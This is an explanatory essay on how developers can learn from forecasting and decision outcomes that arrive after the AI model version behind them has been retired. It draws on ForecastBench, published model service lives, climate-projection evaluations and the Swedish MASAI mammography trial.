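# When outcomes arrive after the AI model that predicted them has been replaced

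## How outcome delays compare with the working life of AI models

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are harder to train and evaluate when the results of their predictions or decisions take months or years to appear, a problem called delayed feedback. For example, a forecast that a borrower will repay a thirty-year mortgage may take three decades to check. AI companies release new models every few months and usually withdraw each one within one to two and a half years. An outcome can therefore arrive when the model that predicted it is no longer in use, and it is then unclear what developers can still learn from the outcome, and about which model.

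*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test in which people and language models (AI programs that read and write text) give probabilities for future events. Every two weeks the organisers draw 1,000 questions from a large bank. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the organisers generate the others from published datasets. A model must give eight probabilities for each dataset question, one for each date 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 and 3,650 days after the forecasts are due.

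The first round was due on 21 July 2024. One question was whether the daily average temperature at the French weather station at Abbeville would be higher on each of the eight later dates than on the due date. The 20 June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, was one of the 17 models in that round. The 7-, 30- and 90-day outcomes were in by 19 October 2024. A second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 22 October 2024, so the first was still available but no longer the newest when the 180-day and 365-day outcomes arrived on 17 January and 21 July 2025. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired both versions on 28 October 2025. The three remaining Abbeville outcomes are due on 21 July 2027, 20 July 2029 and 19 July 2034, the last almost nine years after the retirement.

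Such long forecasts make up a third of the test. In slides for a conference talk, Karger and colleagues say that a model makes about 11,250 forecasts for one set of questions. The number is high because half of the questions are combinations, which ask how likely two events are to happen together, separately or not at all. By the same arithmetic, 3,750 of the forecasts have horizons of three years or more.

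### How developers train, release and withdraw a model

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what text the program produces for a given input. The developer starts with weights that are close to random and adjusts them step by step to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. The collection contains nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff.

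Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces an answer, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) gives the answer a number, the reward. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make high-reward answers more probable. Developers repeat this cycle many times. When the task is to write a computer program, the grader can run the program and return a reward within seconds. For a forecast, the obvious reward is a score that compares the model's probability with what actually happened (the ground truth). The developer cannot calculate that score until resolution, when the question receives its true answer.

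When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and releases them under a name, often with a date attached. Each fixed set of weights is a model version. Most customers of the large companies never hold a copy. They send requests to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can end this access. Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" when it still works but has a retirement date, and "retired" when requests to it fail. The company promises at least 60 days' notice and says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but preview models may get as little as two weeks.

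### How to score a probability

Karger and colleagues use the Brier score. If *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a certain day at Abbeville will be warmer. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the day is warmer and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

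The other common choice, the log score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast of 70% gets −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, if the day is warmer, and −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, if it is not. The two scores differ most over confident mistakes. When a forecaster gives 99% to an event that fails to happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log score, which has no maximum, is 4.6.

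Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score of a forecast *f* is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The forecaster cannot affect the first term on the right, and the second term reaches its minimum of zero when *f* equals *p*. A developer can therefore use the score as a reward without encouraging a model to exaggerate or hedge. The first term represents luck. A forecaster who correctly gives a probability of 70% still scores 0.09 on some questions and 0.49 on others, with an average of 0.21. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a developer who relies on outcomes has to wait for many of them.

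### Feedback lag, release interval and service life

The feedback lag is the time between a prediction or action and when its outcome becomes known. For a forecast, it roughly equals the horizon, which is how far ahead the forecast date is, but it can be somewhat longer. For example, the Abbeville question resolves only after the French weather service publishes its data, and Karger and colleagues keep updating the answers to dataset questions because publishers revise their figures.

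The release interval is the time between one model version and its successor. Anthropic lists the earliest possible retirement date for each of its current models, and these dates appear to fall exactly one year after release. If so, the company released Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026, at intervals of 70, 42, 57 and 60 days. Only two of the eight ForecastBench horizons, 7 and 30 days, are shorter than the longest of these intervals.

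A version's service life is the time from its release to its withdrawal from use. The table below gives ten examples from the lists that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish for their customers. The starting date is the date in the version's full name, with two exceptions. For the Google model it is the release date, and for GPT-4.5 preview it is the version date given by Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. The date in a name can be slightly too early. Claude Haiku 4.5 is dated 1 October 2025, but its earliest retirement date suggests it was released two weeks later. Errors of that size don't affect the comparison with outcomes that take years.

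| Model version | Developer | From | To | Days | Months | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 preview | OpenAI | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | 137 | 4.5 | Withdrawn |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | Google | 24 Sep 2024 | 24 Sep 2025 | 365 | 12.0 | Withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 | 12.0 | Withdrawn |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 | 14.0 | Withdrawn |
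| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 | 16.1 | Scheduled |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 28 Oct 2025 | 495 | 16.3 | Withdrawn |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 676 | 22.2 | Withdrawn |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | OpenAI | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 891 | 29.3 | Scheduled |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 26 Mar 2026 | 1,108 | 36.4 | Withdrawn |
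| GPT-4 (June 2023) | OpenAI | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 1,228 | 40.3 | Date passed |

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but has not yet done so. It had scheduled the shutdown of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for 23 October 2026, and by mid-November it no longer listed that shutdown as upcoming, which suggests that it went ahead.

Most of these working lives are between one and two and a half years. Previews have much shorter ones. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists a release date of 18 November 2025 and a shutdown date of 9 March 2026 for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The two early versions of GPT-4 lasted more than three years. Anthropic's more recent models have mostly had shorter lives, though the decline is not steady. Claude Opus 3 lasted 22 months, Claude Opus 4 lasted 13 and Claude Opus 4.1 lasted 12, but Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic plans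 to retire on 22 January 2027, will have lasted just under 15.

When a model is withdrawn, customers can also lose the versions they have fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which may be the customer's own. A bank might fine-tune a model on its borrowers' repayment records. OpenAI now shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models, so the bank would lose its version along with the original. When OpenAI announced the end of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in November 2023, it exempted the models that customers had fine-tuned from them. Microsoft has had a separate schedule for fine-tuned models on its own platform. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform, so the bank could not use that platform to train on repayment outcomes that arrived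 after that date.

### Superseded, withdrawn or lost

A model that "has been replaced" may have been superseded or withdrawn. A developer supersedes a model by releasing a newer version while the older one keeps working, and withdraws a model by no longer accepting requests to it. Even a withdrawn model can be run again until the last copy of its weights is gone.

When the 180-day outcome for the Abbeville forecasts arrived in January 2025, Anthropic had superseded the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had not withdrawn it. Anyone who found the forecast poor could still put new questions to the same model to look for the cause. When the three-year outcome arrives in July 2027, outsiders will have had no ordinary access to the model for more than twenty months. The weights should still exist, because Anthropic has committed to preserving them for the long term.

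Withdrawal is not always complete. OpenAI may in some cases give a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates, while Amazon and Google set their own dates for the same models on Amazon Bedrock and a platform Google manages.

A model can be replaced without the customer noticing. Google offers "auto-updated" model names, which always point to the latest stable version in a model family. A customer who used such a name for two years without recording the exact version might not be able to tell later which version made each forecast.

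### The argument in five premises

One can state the worry about late outcomes as an argument:

1. Some important outcomes take longer than the service life of the model that predicted them.
2. Developers can learn little about a newer model from a late outcome that concerns an older one.
3. Training needs more rounds of feedback than slow outcomes allow.
4. Past outcomes, which are already known, cannot fill the gap.
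5. So developers depend on short-term signals, and nobody has checked how valid these signals are at long horizons.

The last step is that developers depend on short-term signals and that nobody has checked those signals. The first claim is meant to follow from the four premises before it, but the second does not follow from them and needs its own evidence. The premises are also less closely connected than the numbering suggests. Premise 3 could be true when premise 1 is false, because training might need more rounds than slow outcomes allow even if developers never withdrew a model. And if premise 4 is wrong and past outcomes can fill the gap, developers need not wait for new ones, so it matters much less how long a model stays in service.

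### Which outcomes outlast the model

Premise 1 is the easiest of the five to test because it mostly requires comparing dates. Nine of the 17 models in the first ForecastBench round came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash by September 2025. Anthropic withdrew its four models between July 2025 and April 2026, including Claude 2.1 on 21 July 2025, the day the one-year outcomes came due. OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, GPT-4 and the version of GPT-4o that existed at the time of the round to shut down in September and October 2026. The three-year outcomes come due on 21 July 2027, and none of the nine models is likely to be in ordinary service by then.

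Most of the remaining eight models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5, have published weights that anyone can download, and their developers cannot withdraw copies that users have already saved. A user who keeps the file and a suitable computer can still run Llama 2 in 2034. Premise 1 therefore applies only to models that a company offers solely through its own or its partners' computers. These include most of the best-known commercial models, but not every model that makes forecasts.

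Premise 1 also requires that the slow outcomes be important, and the temperature at Abbeville in 2034 matters little. One of the most important forecasting questions, according to Karger and colleagues, is whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively within ten years. They also mention whether a Democrat will win the 2028 presidential election, which was more than four years away at the time of their first round, longer than the longest service life in the table. Other outcomes are slow by definition, such as five-year survival after a cancer treatment, which takes at least five years to observe.

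A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve "yes" early, but it can resolve "no" only at the end. One example that Karger and colleagues give, from the forecasting site Metaculus, is whether the Cavendish banana will account for less than half of the world's banana exports in any year up to 2034. The same is true of questions about whether a nuclear weapon will be used by a given date. A developer who looked only at the questions that resolved during a model's service life would count the early "yes" answers but miss the "no" answers that came later. A model that gave such events too high a probability would then look better than it was.

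At shorter horizons, whether the outcome arrives while the model is still available depends on when the model makes its forecast. If a model is in service for sixteen months, a one-year forecast from its first week resolves in time, but one from its tenth month does not. More generally, if a model is in service for *L* days, users ask it for forecasts at an even rate, and each outcome takes *h* days to arrive, then only the forecasts from the first *L* − *h* days resolve while the model is still available. Their share of the total is (*L* − *h*)/*L*, or zero if *h* is at least as long as *L*. The next table applies this formula to four of the service lives above.

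| Horizon in days | Claude Opus 4.1 (365 days) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (495 days) | GPT-4o, August 2024 (891 days) | GPT-4, June 2023 (1,228 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 92% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 90 | 75% | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| 180 | 51% | 64% | 80% | 85% |
| 365 | 0% | 26% | 59% | 70% |
| 1,095 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| 1,825 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,650 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The assumption of an even rate is too simple. Customers probably use a model most in its first months, before a successor appears. If so, more of the 180-day and one-year forecasts would resolve in time than the table shows. The zeros would stay the same under any pattern of use. Premise 1 is therefore true at five and ten years for every model in the longer table, and at three years for all but the two early versions of GPT-4. At one year it is true of only some forecasts. At 90 days it is mostly false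 if the question is whether the model is still available, although Anthropic would usually have released a newer one by then.

These results depend on business decisions, which can change. Anthropic has said it hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point, and a company with spare computers could keep its models in service indefinitely. Late outcomes may also go unrecorded. A grant funds the upkeep of ForecastBench until at least mid-2027, which is about when the first three-year forecasts resolve. If the funding ends, Karger and colleagues intend to leave the datasets online. Anyone could then score Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ten-year forecasts by hand, using records such as the temperature at Abbeville in July 2034.

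## What a late outcome says about a newer model

Premise 2 is that developers can learn little about a newer model from a late outcome that concerns an older one. Whether this is true depends on what they want to learn. Suppose a bank used a language model in 2024 to advise on mortgage applications. By the time one of the borrowers stops paying in 2027, the bank has moved to a newer version. The bank might want to know how good the old version was, how to change the version it uses now, or which part of the system caused the mistake.

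Judging the old version is the easiest of these tasks. The bank needs that version's recorded estimates, labeled by version, and enough outcomes to average out luck. It does not need to run the old version again, just as Karger and colleagues do not need the retired Claude model to score its Abbeville forecasts.

The borrower's default is a reason to change the current version only if that version would make the same mistake. The bank can check by giving it the old application. If the current version recommends a refusal, its developer may have corrected the fault, or the version may refuse too many people. To find out which, the bank has to test it on many old applications, including those of borrowers who repaid.

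To find the cause of the mistake, the bank has to examine more than the model. Other software may have retrieved documents and added them to the prompt (the text that the model receives), and a loan officer may have overruled the advice. Working out which component or model version was responsible for an outcome is called credit assignment. It matters here because a new version usually replaces only the weights. If the retrieved documents were out of date, the new version will receive the same bad information, so the old loan's default is a useful warning about the new system too.

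### Forecasts and actions

The temperature at Abbeville does not depend on what any model predicted. A developer can therefore give a newer model the same question, with the information available in July 2024, and score its answer. If the old model gave 70% to a warmer day, the new one gives 90%, and the day is warmer, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01. Premise 2 is false for forecasts of this kind, because the outcome is as informative about the new model as about the old one, as long as the new model's training data did not contain the answer.

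The mortgage is different because the bank acted on the advice, so the outcome depends partly on what the old version recommended. If it recommended a large loan and the borrower defaulted, the size of the repayments may have contributed. The new version might have recommended a smaller loan, and nobody knows whether the borrower would have repaid that one. If the old version recommended a refusal and the bank agreed, there is no repayment record.

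One can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the outcome would have been the same if the model had given a different answer. Some forecasts affect the outcome. If a widely read model gives a bank a high probability of collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse.

Past decisions can also distort an archive of forecasting questions. The bank could ask the new version to predict repayment on all its old loans, but those loans went only to applicants whom the old version or a loan officer approved. A good score would show that the new version can rank approved applicants, but it would show little about how well it can rank applicants the bank turned away, some of whom the new version might approve.

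### Climate projections scored decades later

We can learn much more from an old forecast if the forecasters recorded their assumptions. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares measured temperatures with the projections of climate models published from 1970 to 2007. Each projection combines a model of the climate's physics with an assumption about forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. A projection can therefore be wrong because the physics is wrong, or because people emitted more or less than the modellers assumed.

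To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues made two comparisons. They first compared projected and measured warming over the same years, ending in 2017 at the latest. They then compared the amount of warming for each unit of forcing, using the formula

implied TCR = *F*₂ₓ × Δ*T* / Δ*F*

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity. *F*₂ₓ is the forcing that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, taken here as 3.7 watts per square metre. TCR, the transient climate response, is roughly how much the world would have warmed by the time carbon dioxide had doubled. If modellers assumed emissions that were too high, both Δ*T* and Δ*F* are too large, and the error mostly cancels in the ratio of Δ*T* to Δ*F*.

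Of the 17 projections in the main analysis, 10 were consistent with measured warming over time, and 14 were consistent when forcing was taken into account. A projection counted as consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and measurement included zero.

Scenario B, the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Most of the visible error came from the assumed emissions. The scenario had forcing growing 27% faster than it did, partly because it included too much methane and too many halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model produced roughly a fifth too much warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues found this consistent with the measurements, given the measurements' uncertainty.

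A correct forecast can also hide errors in the model. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection had a skill score of 0.91 for warming over time, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change, but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. Like several other models of the 1970s, it left out the delay while the oceans absorb heat, which made it too sensitive to forcing. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so the temperature score alone made the physics look better than it was.

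The separation is not perfect. Hansen's low-emissions Scenario C used the same model as Scenario B but failed the second comparison. Scenario C assumed that forcing would stay roughly constant after 2000, and the ratio does not measure the model's physics well when assumed and actual forcing differ that much.

Hausfather and colleagues call the old models "operationally obsolete", but they argue that the models' success suggests climate models capture the processes behind warming over several decades. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, drew the stronger conclusion that the record should increase confidence in current models. This inference depends on old and new models sharing the relevant physics. Two versions of a language model may differ in their training data and in all their weights, and a developer cannot point to an equation that both contain. But the developer can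 give both versions the same archived questions and see whether they make the same errors.

The climate comparison was possible only because the modellers had published their assumptions. Hausfather and colleagues included only early papers that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and found 11. They had to read some forcing values off printed graphs. A bank could make its own later analysis easier by storing each default estimate with the unemployment rate its model assumed.

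### Finding the faulty component

A developer who has kept the old model can go further and rerun a case with one component changed. Suppose the old model gave 20% to an event that later happened, after reading documents that were out of date. The developer tries the four combinations of old and new model with the original documents and with better ones that existed at the time:

| | Original documents | Better documents |
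|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% (Brier score 0.64) | 60% (Brier score 0.16) |
| New model | 20% (Brier score 0.64) | 90% (Brier score 0.01) |

The new model is no improvement with the original documents, but it lowers the score by 0.15 with the better ones. The share of the total improvement attributed to the new model therefore depends on whether the developer changes the model or the documents first. One case is also not enough evidence, since any change that raises the probability looks like an improvement when the event happened. The developer would have to repeat the test on many cases, including events that did not happen.

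A model's accuracy can change when its inputs change, even if the model stays the same. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models that identify malignant breast lesions from an ultrasound measurement of tissue stiffness. It compared the same trained models on data from the original imaging software and from an updated version, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. Two models improved with the updated software, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. A hospital that looked only at outcomes could have attributed these differences to a change in the models.

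### Reusing the outcomes of old actions

When people acted on the old model's advice, developers can still use the outcomes if the new model would sometimes choose the same actions. The standard method is importance weighting. It counts an old case more heavily if the new model is more likely than the old one to choose the action in question, and less heavily if it is less likely to:

weight = new model's probability of the action / old model's probability of the action

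Suppose a model must choose between two actions, A and B. The old model chose A 90% of the time, and the new one chooses it 10% of the time. Cases where the old model chose A each get a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and cases where it chose B each get a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Now suppose the log contains 1,000 cases. The old model chose A in 900 of them, and 540 of those turned out well. It chose B in the other 100, and 70 turned out well. The old model's success rate was therefore 610 out of 1,000, or 61%. The estimate for the new model is

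(540 × 0.111 + 70 × 9) / 1,000 = 69%

The method works because each action appears in the log in proportion to the old model's probability of choosing it, and multiplying by the weight replaces that probability with the new model's.

Weighting the cases makes the estimate of 69% less precise, because the estimate then depends mostly on the 100 cases in which the old model chose B. Statisticians often measure this loss by dividing the number of cases by the average squared weight, which here is 0.9 × 0.111² + 0.1 × 9², or about 8.11. The 1,000 logged cases therefore carry about as much information as 1,000/8.11 ≈ 123 cases in which the new model had chosen the actions.

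The loss grows quickly when an outcome depends on several decisions. With five independent decisions in a row, the weights multiply, and the average squared weight becomes 8.11⁵, or about 35,000. The 1,000 logged sequences then carry only as much information as about 0.03 cases. The new model would choose B all five times in 59% of sequences, but the old model did so in only one in 100,000, so a log of 1,000 sequences will almost certainly contain no example of the new model's most common sequence.

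The result is much better when the old and new models behave alike. In the next table, the old model's probability of A stays at 90% while the new model's varies.

| New model's probability of A | Information in 1,000 cases, one decision | Information in 1,000 cases, five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 900 | 590 |
| 50% | 360 | 6 |
| 10% | 123 | 0.03 |

For actions, whether premise 2 is true depends on how much the new version's choices differ from the old one's and how many choices came before the outcome. A bank that makes one decision per mortgage could learn a good deal from its old loans. If an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) makes hundreds of decisions before anyone can judge the result, the same method would fail unless the two versions were almost identical.

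Long written answers raise the same difficulty, because a language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, and the weight for the whole answer is the product of the weights for each of these pieces. A developer can reduce the problem by sorting the answers into a few actions, such as "lend" and "refuse", and comparing the probabilities of those actions.

### What the developer must have logged

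To apply importance weighting to its mortgages, the bank needs a record of everything the old model received, the action it recommended and the probability of that recommendation. It also needs a record of what the loan officer did and an identifier that connects the application to repayments many years later.

Of these items, a bank is most likely to lack the probability that the old system would take each action. Many systems always take the action with the highest score, so the old probability is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. If the old system never approved applicants below a certain income, calculating the weight for approving one of them would require dividing by zero. The system's logs, however extensive, can't show how those loans would have turned out.

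The loan officer causes a further problem, because the relevant probability is that of the bank taking the action, which depends on both the officer and the old model. Suppose the officer overruled refusals for applicants who made a good impression in person, and the log doesn't record these meetings. The approved applicants would then be more reliable than they appear in the records. The new model's estimated success rate would be too high, and weighting by the old model's probabilities would not correct it.

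### A breast-screening trial and its software

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, involves both forecasts and actions. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the other, the radiologists had help from Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

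*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the trial's first report, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how radiologists used the program Transpara. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 or more. The radiologists still decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

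The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The researchers therefore had to follow the women for at least two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the result on 31 January 2026, more than four and a half years after enrolment began. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could also be a small increase, although the cancer-news site ecancer described the result as a 12% reduction. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit of 1.18 met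 that standard.

The trial tested Transpara 1.7.0, but ScreenPoint had a newer version, 2.1, by the time the result appeared. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears latest version of Transpara breast AI software* reports that the company announced US clearance of 2.1 at a conference on 2 December 2024, almost 14 months before Gommers and colleagues published. Hospitals deciding whether to buy the current version had a trial result for an older one.

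In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, for which they already knew the later diagnoses. The examinations work like archived forecasting questions, since a score given years later cannot affect whether a woman had cancer. The table shows how often each version gave the highest score, 10.

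| Group of examinations | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations (117,709) | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that screening found (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Recalls that found no cancer (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |

Version 2.1 was better at recognising cancers that radiologists had found, but not those they had missed. The totals for interval cancers don't show the many changes in individual scores. The newer version raised 23 of the 200 to a score of 10 and lowered 24 that had scored 10.

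Even this archive depends partly on past human decisions. If the Norwegian radiologists overlooked a tumour and it caused no symptoms for more than two years, the woman appears in the data as free of cancer. If version 2.1 correctly gave her image a 10, that score would appear as a mistake in the comparison.

Larsen and colleagues suggest that screening with version 2.1 might find even more cancers than MASAI reported, but say the net benefit is unknown because they could not observe how often radiologists would recall women after seeing the new scores. The recall figures in MASAI came from radiologists using version 1.7.0.

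An examination might get a 9 from version 1.7 and a 10 from version 2.1. With AI support in MASAI, one radiologist would have read it, whereas the same rule with version 2.1 would send it to two. Importance weighting cannot estimate what the second reading would have changed, because the old system's probability of sending a 9 to two radiologists was zero. That second reading could matter. In the Norwegian data, 58 of the cancers found by screening scored below 10 with version 1.7 and 10 with version 2.1. For 23 of these, one of the two radiologists had judged the image normal, so a single reader might have missed the cancer.

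The women in MASAI's standard group provide part of the missing evidence, because two radiologists read all their images. Lång and colleagues said they would store the trial's mammograms so researchers could run updated versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with the trial's outcomes. Such a test could show which cancers version 2.1 would have flagged, but not what the radiologists would have done after seeing the new scores and marks.

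The radiologists strongly affected the result. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the program placed in its extra-high-risk group, although their instructions were to recall everyone in it except obvious false alarms. The benefit also seemed to grow during the trial. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than standard screening among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. Subtracting the earlier counts from the full-trial counts leaves 94 cancers found with AI and 59 without, in groups of about 13,000 women each. The program's version did not change, so new weights cannot explain the difference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the program and perhaps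 trusted it more. The later groups had so few cancers that chance could also explain the difference.

Lång and colleagues expected differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists. If they are right, the trial result should carry over fairly well to a new version in the same clinic, and less well to the old version in a different one. Radiologists interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) raised the related concern that the trial covered only four Swedish centres and one round of screening. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, proposes that future trials keep to one AI version, record which one it is, and use the same rule everywhere for settling disagreements between radiologist and program. According to the review, this rule affects the number of recalls more than the algorithm does.

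A new version number does not always mean a new model. A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used Transpara 1.7.3, which the manufacturer says has the same algorithm as 1.7.0. If so, the MASAI result would apply directly to 1.7.3, as far as the software is concerned. Version 2.1 has a changed design and additional training data, but MASAI still gives reasonable grounds to expect that a similar procedure using it would be no worse than standard screening. MASAI is a poor guide to how many interval cancers that procedure would prevent, which was uncertain even for version 1.7.0.

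### What stored weights make possible

Outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests. Hernström and colleagues say they cannot share Transpara's software because it is a commercial product, so anyone who wants to run version 1.7.0 again depends on ScreenPoint. They also say that data-protection rules prevent them from publishing individual patients' records.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will interview it about its development and use, and keep the answers with a report on the model's deployment.

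Storing a model's weights is cheap compared with keeping the model in service. Anthropic says the cost of public access grows roughly in line with the number of models it offers. Claude Opus 3 has been retired but remains available to paying users of the company's chat service, and to API customers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models.

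A developer who still has the old model's weights and the exact original input can rerun the model on that input after the outcome arrives. Running it many times shows whether a bad answer was typical or unlucky. If the developer also knows the settings that controlled the model's random choices, they can calculate how likely the model was to recommend each action, even if nobody recorded the probability at the time. They can then recover the missing entry in the bank's log and make the comparisons that change one component at a time.

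The weights are much less useful without the inputs. Anthropic's commitment covers the models, the interviews and the reports, but not the prompts and documents that customers supplied. A bank that wants to investigate a default in 2027 must itself have kept the 2024 application and any instructions its software added. If the model used a web page, the bank also needs a copy from that day, because the page may have changed since.

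Stored reasoning can also help. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these may show that the model misread an income figure or relied on an old interest rate. But the steps may leave out whatever determined the answer. A developer can test an explanation, such as a misread income figure, by correcting the figure and running the old model again. The retirement interviews are less useful here because they take place before the late outcomes are known, although a developer with the weights could question the model again afterwards.

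A bank has no repayment records for loans it never made. It can only prepare for this in advance, for example by approving a small random share of borderline applications and recording the probability of approval for each. It would lose money on some of the loans, but it would later have outcomes for applicants whom the old model would normally have refused. In medicine, deliberate randomisation also needs ethical approval. The Swedish authorities gave it for MASAI without requiring written consent, and women could opt out when they came for screening.

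## How many rounds of training a slow outcome allows

Premise 3 is that training needs more rounds of feedback than slow outcomes allow. Some rounds have to happen in sequence, as when a developer corrects a model, sees how the corrected model performs, and corrects it again. With slow outcomes, each round takes a long time. But a developer can collect outcomes in parallel by asking for thousands of forecasts on the same day and waiting once for all the outcomes.

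### The waiting time for 160 updates

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about news events. The model saw only articles published before the forecast date and gave a probability. Its reward was the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

The training used 5,120 questions in batches of 32. The model answered each question four times, and the algorithm updated the weights after each batch. The updated model then answered the next batch, so the run's 5,120/32 = 160 updates had to happen one after another.

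All the events had resolved before training began, so Turtel and colleagues did not have to wait for any outcomes. The next table shows how long the run would have taken if every update had needed new outcomes. It also shows how many complete rounds would fit into the 60 days between the releases of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and into the 495-day service life of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

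| Feedback lag | Time for 160 rounds | Rounds in 60 days | Rounds in 495 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 160 days | 60 | 495 |
| 3 weeks | 9.2 years | 2 | 23 |
| 2 years | 320 years | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts in the actual run were for outcomes a few days to several weeks away, so the middle row is the closest to it. Even with a one-day lag, 160 rounds would take more than twice the longest recent interval between Claude Opus releases.

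### Waiting once for the whole batch

A developer could avoid most of this waiting by asking all 5,120 questions on the same day. With a two-year lag, all the outcomes would arrive after two years instead of 320, and the developer could then make the 160 updates as fast as the computers allowed. The model would still have to produce new answers after each update, but the developer could score them against the same outcomes, because most events don't depend on what a model predicted.

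A model can therefore learn from a batch despite a long lag, but the lag prevents repeated correction. Suppose the two years include a recession, and the model learns to give high probabilities of default. The developer could hold back some questions as a test, but these would cover the same recession. Only forecasts about a later period could show that the model had become too pessimistic, and their outcomes would take another two years to arrive.

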